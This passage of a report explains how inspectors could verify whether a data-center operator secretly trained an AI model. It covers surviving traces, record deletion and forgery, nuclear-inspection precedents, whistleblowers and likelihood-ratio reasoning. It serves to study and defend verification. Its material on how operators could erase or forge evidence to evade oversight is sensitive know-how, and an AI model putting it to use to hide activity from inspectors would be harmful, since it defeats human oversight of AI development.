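Boards returned under warranty still hold their lifetime totals. If a manufacturer shipped a board in March and received it back 70 days later with 1,500 hours of driver time, the board had been switched on for most of that period. An inspector could use a few hundred such boards to test a claim that the whole cluster had stayed off. It isn't publicly known which totals NVIDIA reads from returned boards or how long it keeps them, so the inspector would have to ask before the manufacturer repaired or scrapped the boards. Each board's driver time also stops accumulating when the board fails,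 so one that broke in the first week of the run would have no record of the rest.

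## Which traces survive deliberate cleanup?

The traces most likely to survive a deliberate cleanup are mostly outside the data center. With a few weeks' notice, an operator could delete or alter most of the records on its own computers, but it has much less control over a utility's meter readings, a bank's payment records or what a former technician remembers. These outside traces are also among the least specific. They can show that a site used enough electricity for a large run, or that somebody paid for the accelerators, but seldom that the machines were training a model.

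### Comparing the traces

Whether a trace survives depends mainly on who can alter it and whether someone else has a copy. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogs the evidence that AI development leaves for criminal investigators, and companies other than the developer may hold several of the items. A broker that sold training data may still have the data, correspondence about the price and a log of the download. An outside labeling service may have records of its work.

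Deleting or editing records can itself leave evidence. Many systems number their log entries in order, so a missing number can show that somebody deleted an entry. An old backup may contain the original version of an edited file. Logs designed to reveal any change would be far better, but somebody has to set them up before the run.

A forged record also has to agree with other records of the same events. The IAEA relies heavily on comparing a state's declarations with IAEA inspectors' findings and with other information, such as news reports and what governments tell it about one another. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, argues that the system works because of this cross-checking.

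The ratings in the table are rough judgments based on these four tests. They assume the operator controls its own building but not its suppliers, the utility or the banks. If the operator is a state, it may control those too.

| Trace | Holder | Usual lifetime | Chance of surviving cleanup | What it can still prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity readings | Utility, grid operator | 1 year or more | High | An upper limit on computing, and often when a large load stopped |
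| Fast grid recordings | Utility, grid operator | Days to years | High, if they exist | Many machines worked in step |
| Payments, contracts and invoices | Banks, customers, suppliers | Several years | High | Who paid for the accelerators |
| Repair and return records | Manufacturer, contractors | Varies, rarely published | High | Particular accelerators were at the site and failed |
| Archived thermal images | Satellite companies, space agencies | Years | High, if they exist | Cooling equipment was hot on a given date |
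| Carrier's traffic records | Network carrier | Weeks to months | High until they expire | A large transfer between two sites |
| Memories | Staff, contractors, suppliers | Years, though details fade | Medium | What the run was for, whose it was, and whether a cleanup took place |
| Accelerators' lifetime totals | Operator, inside the device | Life of the device | Medium | Time in service and memory faults |
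| Drives' lifetime totals | Operator, inside the device | Life of the drive | Low to medium | How much data each drive has written |
| Cooling and internal power logs | Operator | Operator's choice | Low | How much heat the site produced |
| Scheduler and login records | Operator | Weeks to no limit | Low | The run's size, dates and account |
| Network and accelerator telemetry | Operator | Days to months | Low | Machines exchanged data or worked in step |
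| Checkpoints and training logs | Operator | Until deleted | Low | Training took place, and roughly how much |

How long a trace usually lasts is a poor guide to whether it will survive a deliberate cleanup. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence about AI systems by how quickly it disappears on its own, from the contents of the machines' memory to model files and training history. They advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. That advice suits accidents, but in a deliberate cleanup an operator would probably delete checkpoints first, even though they can last for years if nobody touches them. An inspector who suspects a cleanup should therefore secure checkpoints early.

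### Why forgery is harder than deletion

If an administrator removes the example run from the scheduler's database, 20,000 accelerators have no recorded work for 60 days, but the electricity bill stays the same. To fill the gap, the operator has to invent another account of those 60 days that agrees with records the operator does not control.

If the operator claimed that the accelerators were idle, it would have to explain the electricity bill. Idle machines at the example site would draw about 7 MW, or 10 GWh over the 60 days, but the utility billed for 40.3 GWh. The operator would also have to explain the heat in the cooling logs and the hundreds of hardware failures.

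A claim that the accelerators were serving users is harder to disprove, because busy inference can leave much the same physical traces as training. But a service of that size normally has customers, and it would have to earn about $72 million to cover the cost of the accelerators alone. The inspector can ask who the customers were, look for their payments and contact some of them. This check is much weaker if the operator says its own staff were the only users.

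Each additional record makes forgery harder only if it is independent of the others. Suppose a forged account has an 80% chance of agreeing with any one record. With ten independent records, the chance that it agrees with all of them is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If all ten records came from the same database, the chance could still be close to 80%, because a single change to the database might alter them all. Ten reports from the operator's monitoring system may therefore be weaker evidence than one electricity bill and one repair invoice.

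### When is a missing record suspicious?

A gap is evidence of a hidden run only if honest operators are less likely to have one. An inspector can express this as a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(gap if there was a hidden run) ÷ P(gap if there was not)

If a monitoring system deletes its readings after 15 days and the inspector arrives 30 days after the pause, the readings from the run will be gone whether or not anyone erased them deliberately. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the missing readings are not evidence of a cleanup.

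As an invented example, suppose a site has kept its job records for five years and only two months are missing. If half of the operators hiding a run would leave such a gap, and 2% of honest operators would lose the same records by accident, the gap is 25 times as likely when the operator is hiding a run. But if only one operator in a hundred were hiding a run, about 80% of such gaps would still come from honest operators, so even a suspicious gap may not be enough to show that an operator hid a run.

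Automatic deletion usually removes everything older than a certain date, so a two-month gap with older entries still in place suggests another cause, such as deliberate deletion, a failed disk or a broken monitoring program. Different systems also tend to keep records for different periods, so routine deletion is a poor explanation if the scheduler's database, the cooling logs and the repair tickets all lack the same 60 days. The inspector should still check whether all three were on the same failed storage system.

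The inspector should also ask for the operator's written retention rules and the date they were last changed. A short retention period is easy to accept if the rule is years old and applies at all the operator's sites, but much less so if the operator shortened the period at one site the day after learning of the inspection.

US federal civil courts similarly distinguish deliberate destruction of electronic records from careless loss. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved such records for a lawsuit but lost them because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them. If the records cannot be replaced and their loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can presume that the records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of them.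 Routine deletion before anyone could foresee a lawsuit therefore normally brings no penalty under this rule.

A state that runs a data center is more likely to face an international body than a US judge. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice considered whether Albania was responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters. The court gave Britain more freedom to rely on indirect evidence because Albania alone controlled the territory, but it required that evidence to leave no room for reasonable doubt. It also drew no conclusion from Britain's refusal to hand over naval orders that Britain considered secret. Under that precedent, a state that withheld logs for security reasons would not necessarily lose its case.

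Baker and colleagues note that inspectors under an AI agreement could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has committed a violation, as they can in nuclear nonproliferation. The agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation. Deleting records after an inspection is announced could count as refusing to cooperate, so the inspector would not have to prove what the records had contained.

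### The used Seagate drives

A hard drive fraud shows how one set of usage counters can survive when someone resets another. In January 2025, a reader of the German technology site Heise bought two Seagate server drives that a retailer had sold as new. Their standard health counters, called SMART values, looked normal. But a second set that Seagate stores, called FARM (Field Accessible Reliability Metrics), showed 10,000 hours of use for one drive and 15,000 for the other. Seagate confirmed that people can reset SMART values and said that the FARM hours were probably correct, according to Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*.

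Almost 200 readers soon reported similar drives, with an average of about 25,000 hours of use, or nearly three years. Heise's *Hard disk fraud* suggests that many came from data centers in China that had used them for Chia, a cryptocurrency based on storage space. The sellers had reset the counters that most buyers check, but not the other set.

The forgeries then improved, and some drives had the serial numbers of newer drives, new labels and several years of apparent warranty. Each false detail had to match other evidence, and Heise's *Ironwolf also affected* lists the mismatches that remained. The FARM data still contained the real operating hours and production date. Labels were slightly out of place, and connectors showed wear. The warranty ended exactly five years after the printed production date, whereas Seagate normally adds a few months for shipping. Seagate's records also showed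 that it had first delivered a drive with one of these serial numbers to a customer in the United States, not in Europe.

Eventually the fraudsters falsified the FARM hours too. The SMART and FARM totals on these drives no longer revealed the fraud, so buyers had to check the hours FARM logged for each read-write head. In Heise's *Even more sophisticated*, Seagate explains that FARM draws on several internal logs, so clearing one of them affects what FARM reports. The FARM counters were therefore less independent than they had seemed.

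In May 2025, Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff raided a workshop outside Kuala Lumpur and seized almost 700 Seagate drives. According to Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*, they found the workshop because a sales manager had noticed suspiciously low prices online, and the six men working there described what they did. The workshop was also resetting Toshiba and Western Digital drives. Fraud with those drives is harder to prove because, unlike Seagate's, they do not keep a second record that resists erasure.

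These cases suggest that an inspector should not put much weight on a drive's lifetime totals. A storage system for the example run might use 260 drives, fewer than that one small workshop had in stock. The fraudsters also had the harder task, because a new drive should have almost no hours on it, while a total that was a few weeks too low would attract little attention in a working data center. And the known cases include only the forgeries that somebody noticed. Any seller who changed every counter consistently may have gone undetected.

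There appears to be no public report of anyone altering the lifetime totals on 20,000 accelerators, perhaps because few people have had a reason to try.

### Plutonium samples in North Korea

In May 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The agency's inspectors took samples at the plant, including smears from inside its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how the samples contradicted the declaration.

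The samples contained a natural clock. Plutonium has several isotopes, or forms with different atomic masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, its ratio to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately:

e^(0.0485t) − 1

This gives a ratio of about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The IAEA's measurements suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Wiping down a glove box can remove most of the plutonium, but it does not reset the ratio in the remaining specks.

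The agency also compared the mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste with that in the product. The two should have matched if they came from the same fuel, but they did not. North Korea replied that older waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Some US and IAEA officials thought explanations like this could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove-box measurements.

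North Korea had also tried to hide two suspected waste sites. US satellite photographs taken over many years showed that it had covered one with earth and landscaping. At the other, it had piled soil around the lower floor of a two-story building so that the building looked one story tall. According to a US official whom Albright cites, this happened shortly before the inspections began. Inspectors who visited the building in September 1992 saw no sign of a lower floor. But North Korea could not alter the older photographs, which were in another government's archive.

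The samples showed that North Korea's declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the undeclared amount could be "grams or kilograms". North Korea refused access to the two sites and did not provide adequate records. The agency's board found that North Korea had broken its obligations and that inspectors could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material, but it did not find that North Korea had built a weapon.

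In 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer tell where each fuel rod had been. The rods survived, but inspectors needed their original positions to reconstruct the reactor's history. The IAEA's director general told the UN Security Council that the agency's ability to determine whether nuclear material had been diverted in the past had been "seriously eroded". Inspectors at an AI data center could lose similar information if the operator kept its accelerators but mixed up or discarded the records of which machines had worked together.

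### A renovated workshop in Iran

In February 2003, Iran acknowledged that it had made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to enrich it, which means increasing its share of the isotope uranium-235. Iran said it had never tested centrifuges there with nuclear material. Inspectors visited in March, but Iran did not let them take samples until August.

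By then, Iran had changed the building considerably, saying it was turning a storage area into a laboratory. The IAEA warned in its August report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), that the work might make its samples less accurate. The samples still contained particles of low- and high-enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared.

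The agency presented these results to Iran in September. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop in 1999 and 2002, according to another IAEA report with the same title, issued in November. Inspectors had also found 1.9 kg of gas missing from two cylinders, which Iran had blamed on leaking valves and summer heat. Iran now said it had used that gas in the tests.

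However, the particles did not prove that Iran had enriched the uranium itself. Iran said that the high-enriched uranium had arrived on imported parts, and by 2005 the agency's analysis tended to support this for most of the particles. Similarly, a checkpoint found in a data center does not prove that the model was trained there, because the checkpoint may have come from somewhere else.

### Does computing leave anything as hard to remove as isotopes?

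Some evidence of a training run may well survive deliberate cleanup. A cleanup cannot undo the ageing of the chips or the run's electricity use, which an outside company has usually measured.

An operator that pauses a run can't delete everything, because it has to keep at least one checkpoint or lose the model and everything it spent on the run. A model that it later releases may also carry clues besides its parameters. Staeves and colleagues mention that some companies train their models to memorize an artificial piece of data as a mark of origin. The model's performance could also be a clue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes tests for unexplained gains in ability among 28 possible verification methods. A better algorithm could also explain such a gain, so the gain alone would justify investigation but wouldn't be proof.

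The stronger argument is that an operator can remove every trace specific to training. Those traces are all data, which the operator can erase completely if it finds every copy. It can also move the one checkpoint it needs to another building. The physical traces are less informative than those in nuclear work, where the mix of isotopes in a speck of plutonium can indicate both what happened and when. Electricity use can't show what the computing was for, and the ageing of a chip can't show when it happened.

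Computing may have more in common with underground nuclear tests than with plutonium separation. The shaking from an underground test was difficult to hide, but in 1963 seismologists could not always tell it from an earthquake, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. The US and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections were needed to investigate ambiguous events, and the test ban they signed that year left out underground tests.

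The closest computing equivalent of a contaminated glove box is probably the set of small, unplanned copies left behind, such as a cached file, a log sent with a support request or an old backup. Like uranium dust, these copies can turn up where the operator did not think to clean. But they are far less certain to exist, and many expire within months. Uranium particles can last much longer. Israel bombed a suspected reactor at Deir Ezzor in Syria in 2007. In samples from 2024, the IAEA found processed uranium at a site allegedly linked to the reactor, according to Seed Daily. Syria's new authorities said they had no information to explain the particles.

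### What staff, contractors and suppliers remember

Some people know what a run was for, and an operator cannot delete that knowledge. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as maintenance workers and suppliers' employees.

A secret run would involve fewer people, but even a small chance that each will talk can add up. If n people each have an independent probability p of reporting the run, the chance that at least one does is:

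1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 95% for 300 people but only 18% for 20. In practice, the probabilities are not independent. An operator can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and punishing one person may frighten the rest into silence. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the effectiveness of both whistleblower programs and interviews as unclear.

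Different people can support different findings. A technician who replaced accelerators every day can say that the halls were busy, but may not know what the machines were computing. A researcher may know the model and its purpose, but not which building it trained in. An accountant may know who paid. A cleanup can also create new witnesses, because people have to order it and carry it out.

To help whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognize false statements. Regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors would make it harder for an employer or government to suppress reports. Paying whistleblowers may also help. Scher points to a US program for reporting financial violations, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion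 since 2010.

People who fear their own government need more than a reward. Scher and Thiergart propose asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Scher adds that the guarantees could extend to the whistleblower's family. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the EU's general whistleblower protections already cover people who report breaches of its AI Act. It also suggests that states may need a further agreement before AI whistleblowing can qualify someone for asylum.

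Interviews can reveal a violation even when nobody intends to report it. Scher notes that inspectors already have the right to interview staff at facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews about AI in neutral places, with guarantees of safety. They rate interviews and whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year, much sooner than most technical methods.

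An interview is more useful if the inspector already has some records. If the utility's data shows a sudden drop on a particular night, the inspector can ask several employees separately what happened then. Employees who have agreed on a general story may not have agreed on such details. The questions have to stay within limits set in advance, because the employees also know trade secrets. Lie detectors would add little for now. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, though he thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

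Nuclear inspectors have often depended on human sources and on governments that have them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that an earlier IAEA system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors now also investigate suspect sites after tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iran, the IAEA interviewed the person who had led centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001, but only after Iran had admitted to the tests.

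Testimony can also be wrong or impossible to check. According to WISE International, a former official at a North Korean reprocessing plant defected to South Korea in May 1994 and alleged that the North had secretly extracted 12 kg of plutonium. That figure is within the 6 to 13 kg range that Albright considered possible, but similar estimates were already public, so the match does not show that the official knew the amount independently. A witness could likewise correctly report that a training run happened but badly misjudge its size.

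Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over more engineering work, which would leave fewer witnesses who understand what a run is for. They suggest developers might have to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but someone could remove that training. The people who build and maintain data centers may be harder to replace, so an inspector might still find a technician who remembers two months of constant repairs, even if hardly anyone knew what the machines were training.

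## How could an inspector combine the traces into a finding?

A single trace probably can't show whether a hidden training run took place, so an inspector has to combine several that each support part of the case. Nuclear inspectors reconstruct a reactor's past activity in much the same way, and forensic scientists have rules for weighing evidence from different sources. Both approaches can help at a data center. The inspector may still be wrong, and a false accusation could expose an honest operator's secrets or damage the agreement.

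### Reconstructing a reactor's past from its records

Nuclear archaeology reconstructs what a nuclear facility did in the past, usually to estimate how much plutonium or enriched uranium it produced. For reactors, most methods use physical samples. According to *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024), these have mostly come from permanent parts of the reactor, such as the graphite around the fuel. The paper develops a statistical method for inferring a reactor's operation from the isotopes in its waste. Samples can give precise results but are hard to obtain. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) puts the error of two established methods at about 1 to 5%, but both need several hundred samples, and one requires drilling sizable holes in the graphite.

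In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) used operating records instead. They tested the idea on JEEP II, a 2 MW research reactor in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its archive holds handwritten logbooks, paper rolls from chart recorders and, from the early 2000s, digital files. The researchers assumed they had no records prepared specially for international inspectors, so their position was similar to that of an inspector at an unprepared data center.

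They chose a week in early 2010 and compared two measurements for one day, February 6. Detectors around the reactor tank produced a current that rose and fell with the reactor's power, and a digital recorder stored it every 20 seconds. A chart recorder logged the temperature of the water entering and leaving the core. If the water flows at a constant rate, the difference between the two temperatures is proportional to the reactor's power. At full power, the difference was 6.15 °C.

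The two records matched. The reactor had shut down six times that day and produced 67.1% of the energy it would have produced at constant full power. For the whole week the figure was 66.9%, which gives the energy released:

0.669 × 7 days × 2 MW ≈ 9.4 megawatt-days

At a reactor suited to making plutonium, an inspector could add up such figures between refuelings to calculate how much plutonium had built up in the fuel. Reistad and colleagues have only begun to do this for JEEP II, as a test of the method.

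The match is convincing because the instruments measured different physical quantities and stored them on different media. To hide an extra day of operation, someone would have had to alter the paper roll, the digital file and the operators' handwritten entries, made at least hourly. A data center's electricity meter, cooling logs and accelerator counters could support one another similarly. But a reactor's energy output is closely related to the plutonium it makes, whereas a data center can use the same energy for training or inference.

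The researchers also had help that an inspector might not get. An experienced member of the reactor's staff explained the records, and Reistad and colleagues write that some entries would otherwise have been difficult to interpret. Nobody had a reason to mislead the researchers, either. If inspectors had reasonable doubts about whether records were authentic, Reistad and colleagues expect that they would return to physical samples, but a data center has no equally informative samples.

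There is little public evidence of how the method works in a dispute. In 2008, North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of operating records to support its plutonium declaration, but little is known about what the reviewers concluded. Reistad and colleagues wonder why a party would forge records when it could say they were lost. An inspector at a data center should probably expect more missing records than forged ones.

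### TRACE, a set of rules for data centers

The closest equivalent for data centers is TRACE, short for Telemetry Rules for Accelerator-Cluster Evidence. This 2026 study asks what telemetry lets an auditor detect, rule out and attribute. Its code, specifications and results are public as the *TRACE artifact*, but the written study is not, and there appears to be no published paper. (The files do mention a conference submission.)

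TRACE defines 15 observables, which are features an auditor can look for in a cluster's telemetry and other records, and gives rules for interpreting them. It also includes a model for weighing the evidence, so a strong sign can count for more than a weak one.

The developers ran the rules on 20,284 synthetic cases from 24 families. They warn that the share of correct answers measures only internal consistency, because the expected answers use the same thresholds as the rules. Suppose a rule flags any job that uses more than 10,000 accelerators. It will flag a synthetic job with 12,000, and the expected answer will also be "flagged". The match shows that the code follows its rule, but not that the rule would find a real hidden run. The developers also chose how many cases of each kind to generate, so the mix does not reflect how common hidden runs are.

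The study includes two cases based on real telemetry. In one, the researchers ran a schedule of 19 labeled time windows on a cluster while a program passively recorded the cluster's telemetry. They therefore knew what the machines were doing in each window, which a real inspector would not. They did not administer the cluster, and its operator agreed to the study but not to publication of the raw data, so outsiders can read the analysis code and its output but can't repeat the analysis on the original measurements.

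The other case uses records from a cloud account. The researchers published only coarse values, because unusual combinations of hardware, dates and costs could identify the customer even with the names removed. To calculate the amount of computing from the records, TRACE lists a peak speed for each type of chip. These speeds are deliberately set high, and some are for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, a feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. On an H100, that peak is about four times the usual 16-bit speed.

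Generous speeds suit an upper limit because they make the auditor unlikely to underestimate the computation. But they can also make the limit too high to be useful. If the example's accelerators had the same fourfold advantage, the upper limit for 28.8 million chip-hours would be about 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times what the run used. The developers say none of their conclusions ruling out a run depend on these speeds.

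### Checking a declaration against the meter

The example run shows how an inspector could test an operator's account. Suppose the operator declares that its 20,000 accelerators did 10 million chip-hours of inference over the 60 days and were idle for the remaining 18.8 million. A busy accelerator uses 1.4 kW, including cooling, and an idle one uses 0.4 kW. The expected energy is:

10 million × 1.4 kW + 18.8 million × 0.4 kW ≈ 21.5 GWh

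The utility's meter shows 40.3 GWh, so 18.8 GWh is unexplained. Each accelerator uses an extra 1 kW when busy, so the gap equals 18.8 million chip-hours of undeclared work. At the example's usual speed, that is enough for about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

This is less than the 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the run actually used, because the operator falsely declared the other 10 million chip-hours as inference. The energy account can detect only the part of the run that the operator declared as idle time. To find the rest, the inspector would have to check whether the declared inference took place.

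The operator might reply that its idle machines use more power than the inspector assumed. That would explain the whole gap only if each idle machine used 1.4 kW, as much as a busy one. The inspector can test this by leaving some machines idle for an hour and measuring their power use. A mistake about the power of busy machines would matter more. If busy machines used 10% more than assumed, the gap would shrink to about 15.3 million chip-hours, still more than half of the run.

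Something else might have been using electricity through the same meter. The gap corresponds to a steady 13 MW for 60 days, so the inspector should look for equipment that could use that much, such as another tenant's servers. An operator with such a tenant should be able to produce a contract and show the inspector the machines.

### If the operator declares full-time inference

The operator could avoid the gap by declaring 28.8 million chip-hours of inference. The expected energy would then be 40.3 GWh, equal to the meter reading, so the inspector would need other evidence that the inference actually happened.

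Baker and colleagues suggest one approach. The inspector first establishes how many operations the declared work required, then calculates how many chip-hours it would have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose the operator says it was serving a trillion-parameter model and has records of 5.2 trillion tokens read or written. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so this work required about 10²⁵ FLOP. The result depends heavily on how efficiently the accelerators worked.

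| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.2 million | 21.6 million |
| 20% | 14.4 million | 14.4 million |
| 10% | 28.8 million | None |

According to Baker and colleagues, utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. An inspector who assumed that the operator was as efficient as possible could accuse an honest operator whose service was slow. Baker and colleagues suggest using a utilization that operators can achieve in practice and helping inefficient operators reach it. But that help cannot change how a service ran two months ago. If the operator still has the old software, the inspector could instead run it on a few of the same machines and measure its speed.

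The inspector can also check the token records against the invoices that some of the largest customers received. The prompts may be gone for legitimate reasons, because some AI companies let customers choose to have no data kept. If network taps had already been recording fingerprints of everything that entered and left the data center, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes, the inspector could ask the operator to produce selected data and check that it matched the fingerprints.

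The inspector can also check the scheduler and storage. An inference service normally runs on many groups of machines that start and stop independently as demand changes, so a single job on 2,500 servers would be hard to reconcile with the declaration. An operator running only inference would also have little reason to write 20 PB of checkpoints, since the model and the text of 5.2 trillion tokens would take up only about 23 TB. Finding neither would not clear the operator, because it may have deleted the job's records and the checkpoints.

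Baker and colleagues note that physical measurements may leave a "menu of options" for how a chip could have been used. For example, the same electricity could have powered one large training run or the generation of trillions of tokens of inference. The operator can account for the electricity by showing the results of a permitted use. This is fairer than asking it to prove that no training took place, but an operator could still struggle to comply if its customers' data was secret or if it routinely deleted the results.

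### How likelihood ratios combine

An inspector can assess any observation with the likelihood ratio used earlier to judge a missing record, by comparing how probable the observation is under each of two explanations. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for experts in England and Wales, recommends this approach where an expert has to compare competing accounts.

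The table uses invented probabilities to compare three explanations for the example. The operator may have run inference full-time, as it declared. It may instead have trained a model, or run a large scientific simulation that the agreement allows but the operator wants to keep secret.

| Observation | Probability if hidden training | Probability if inference | Probability if secret simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
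| The meter shows 40.3 GWh | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Customer records cover only a quarter of the declared work | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Thousands of servers stopped together several times a day | 60% | 3% | 60% |
| A storage report lists large new sets of files every hour | 30% | 1% | 10% |

If the observations are independent under each explanation, the inspector can multiply their likelihood ratios. For hidden training against inference, the calculation is:

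1 × 8 × 20 × 30 = 4,800

Together, the traces are 4,800 times as likely if the operator was secretly training as if it was running inference. The electricity bill doesn't affect this ratio because it is equally likely in either case. The traces are only 3 times as likely under secret training as under a secret simulation, because a simulation can also involve stopping thousands of servers together and saving large files.

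A ratio of 4,800 does not mean that the chance of innocence is 1 in 4,800. This mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The inspector also has to consider how likely each explanation was before seeing the evidence:

odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 data centers like this one hides a training run, 1 in 100 hides a permitted simulation, and the rest run inference as declared. After the four observations, the probability of inference falls to about 5%, so the declaration is almost certainly false. But the probability of hidden training is only about 22%, compared with about 73% for a hidden simulation. An inspector who had considered only training and inference would have put the probability of training at about 83%.

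A trace specific to training could change this estimate substantially. If the inspector also recovered part of a checkpoint with optimizer state, and such a find was 100 times as likely under hidden training as under either alternative, the probability of training would rise from 22% to about 97%. A cloud provider's record of the number format used might also help rule out a simulation, since *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that AI commonly uses less precise formats than most scientific computing. But it describes such detailed monitoring of an individual customer as unusual.

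These numbers are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, and nobody has collected data on hidden training runs. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes a similar problem in nuclear arms control. It considers modeling inspections with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain events and give the probabilities connecting them. These networks can combine measurements with experts' beliefs, but there is little earlier data for setting the probabilities or deciding which events to link.

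An inspector should therefore try a range of values. If the hourly files were 3 times as likely under hidden training as under inference, rather than 30 times, the combined ratio would fall from 4,800 to 480. The Forensic Science Regulator wants experts with limited data to give only an order of magnitude, and experts who rely entirely on experience to express the ratio in words. On its scale, a ratio of about 3 is at the boundary between no support and slight support. A ratio in the tens means the observations are "more probable" under one explanation, and one in the thousands means "very much more probable".

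A search that finds nothing also has a likelihood ratio. In the worst case, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% of disguised training and missed 57%. With a false-positive rate of about 3%, it would correctly clear about 97% of other work. A negative result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.57 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.6, which is only weak evidence in the operator's favor.

### Why the inspector must not count one source twice

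Suppose management controllers recorded that thousands of servers stopped together, and the scheduler's database and a weekly report for the operator's managers list the same stops. If the scheduler got its information from the controllers, and the report's author copied it from the scheduler, all three records contain one observation. An inspector who counted its ratio of 20 three times would raise the combined figure from 4,800 to 1.92 million without any new evidence.

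For two observations, the correct calculation is:

combined ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Once the inspector knows what the controllers recorded, a copy of the same information adds nothing, so its ratio is 1. The copy may still help show that nobody edited the controllers' logs afterward.

Records from different companies can also share a source. A utility's bill and a grid operator's archive may both rely on one meter. If the meter was wrong, both records would be wrong by the same amount. An independent measurement of the heat in the cooling water would be more useful than a third copy of the meter reading.

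It can be harder to notice that observations are related when they share an innocent cause. For example, one storage failure could delete both customer records and job records. For each pair of observations, the inspector should ask whether one event could have produced both. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that treating related evidence as independent can exaggerate its strength. It also suggests that combining evidence from different fields normally requires someone with experience in each.

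### How false alarms limit an accusation

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false accusations if inspectors check a lot of sites. Suppose they test stored power data from 1,000 data centers, two of which are hiding a training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports an 87% detection rate for its strongest disguise and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. At those rates, the inspectors would expect about 1.7 correct alarms and one false one, so more than a third of the alarms would point to innocent operators.

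The paper also tests individual five-minute windows, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per window. A 60-day record contains 17,280 such windows, so an innocent site would trigger about 173 false alarms. An inspector who searched the record for one suspicious window would almost always find one, even if the site were innocent.

The rate also depends on what the innocent sites are doing. The 0.1% figure comes from simulated data centers running inference alongside some small training and fine-tuning jobs. If 20 of the 1,000 sites were running simulations with a rhythm like training's, the test would probably flag nearly all of them, giving inspectors about 20 false alarms for fewer than two correct ones. The test could still be a good way to choose sites for a closer look, but an alarm alone would be a poor basis for an accusation.

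Prior suspicion changes the calculation. If the inspectors tested only ten sites, chosen because of employees' reports, and two were hiding runs, a false alarm would be unlikely. But an inspector who chose a site because of an employee's report should not later count that report as new evidence against it.

### An order of work on site

The inspector has to preserve evidence before analyzing it. A reasonable order would be:

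1. Freeze the records. The operator turns off automatic deletion, keeps the machines powered on and stops all changes to the relevant storage.
2. Copy the shortest-lived records. These include the contents of server memory, the accelerators' energy totals and any telemetry that expires within days. If the inspector suspects a cleanup, checkpoints belong in this step too.
3. Obtain outside copies from utilities, network carriers, manufacturers, banks and any cloud provider.
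4. Compare the records with one another and with the operator's declaration.
5. Interview staff and contractors about specific events.
6. Ask the operator to explain whatever remains inconsistent.

The inspector should get the operator's declaration in writing before revealing any outside records. Otherwise, an operator who saw the electricity bill could choose a declaration to match it, as in the full-time inference case. The inspector can send requests to outside companies on the first day, since some of their records may also be about to expire.

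A cryptographic hash, the kind of short string used in a commitment, can help an inspector tell whether a record has changed since the hash was taken. Reistad and colleagues published the hash of one of JEEP II's data files so that future researchers can check that nobody has changed it since July 2021. That hash does not show whether anyone changed the file between 2010, when the reactor's recorder created it, and 2021. Similarly, a hash taken on the first day of an inspection can reveal later edits to a log, but not an earlier cleanup. The inspector also needs a secure copy of the log, perhaps under seals from both sides, because a hash does not preserve the file.

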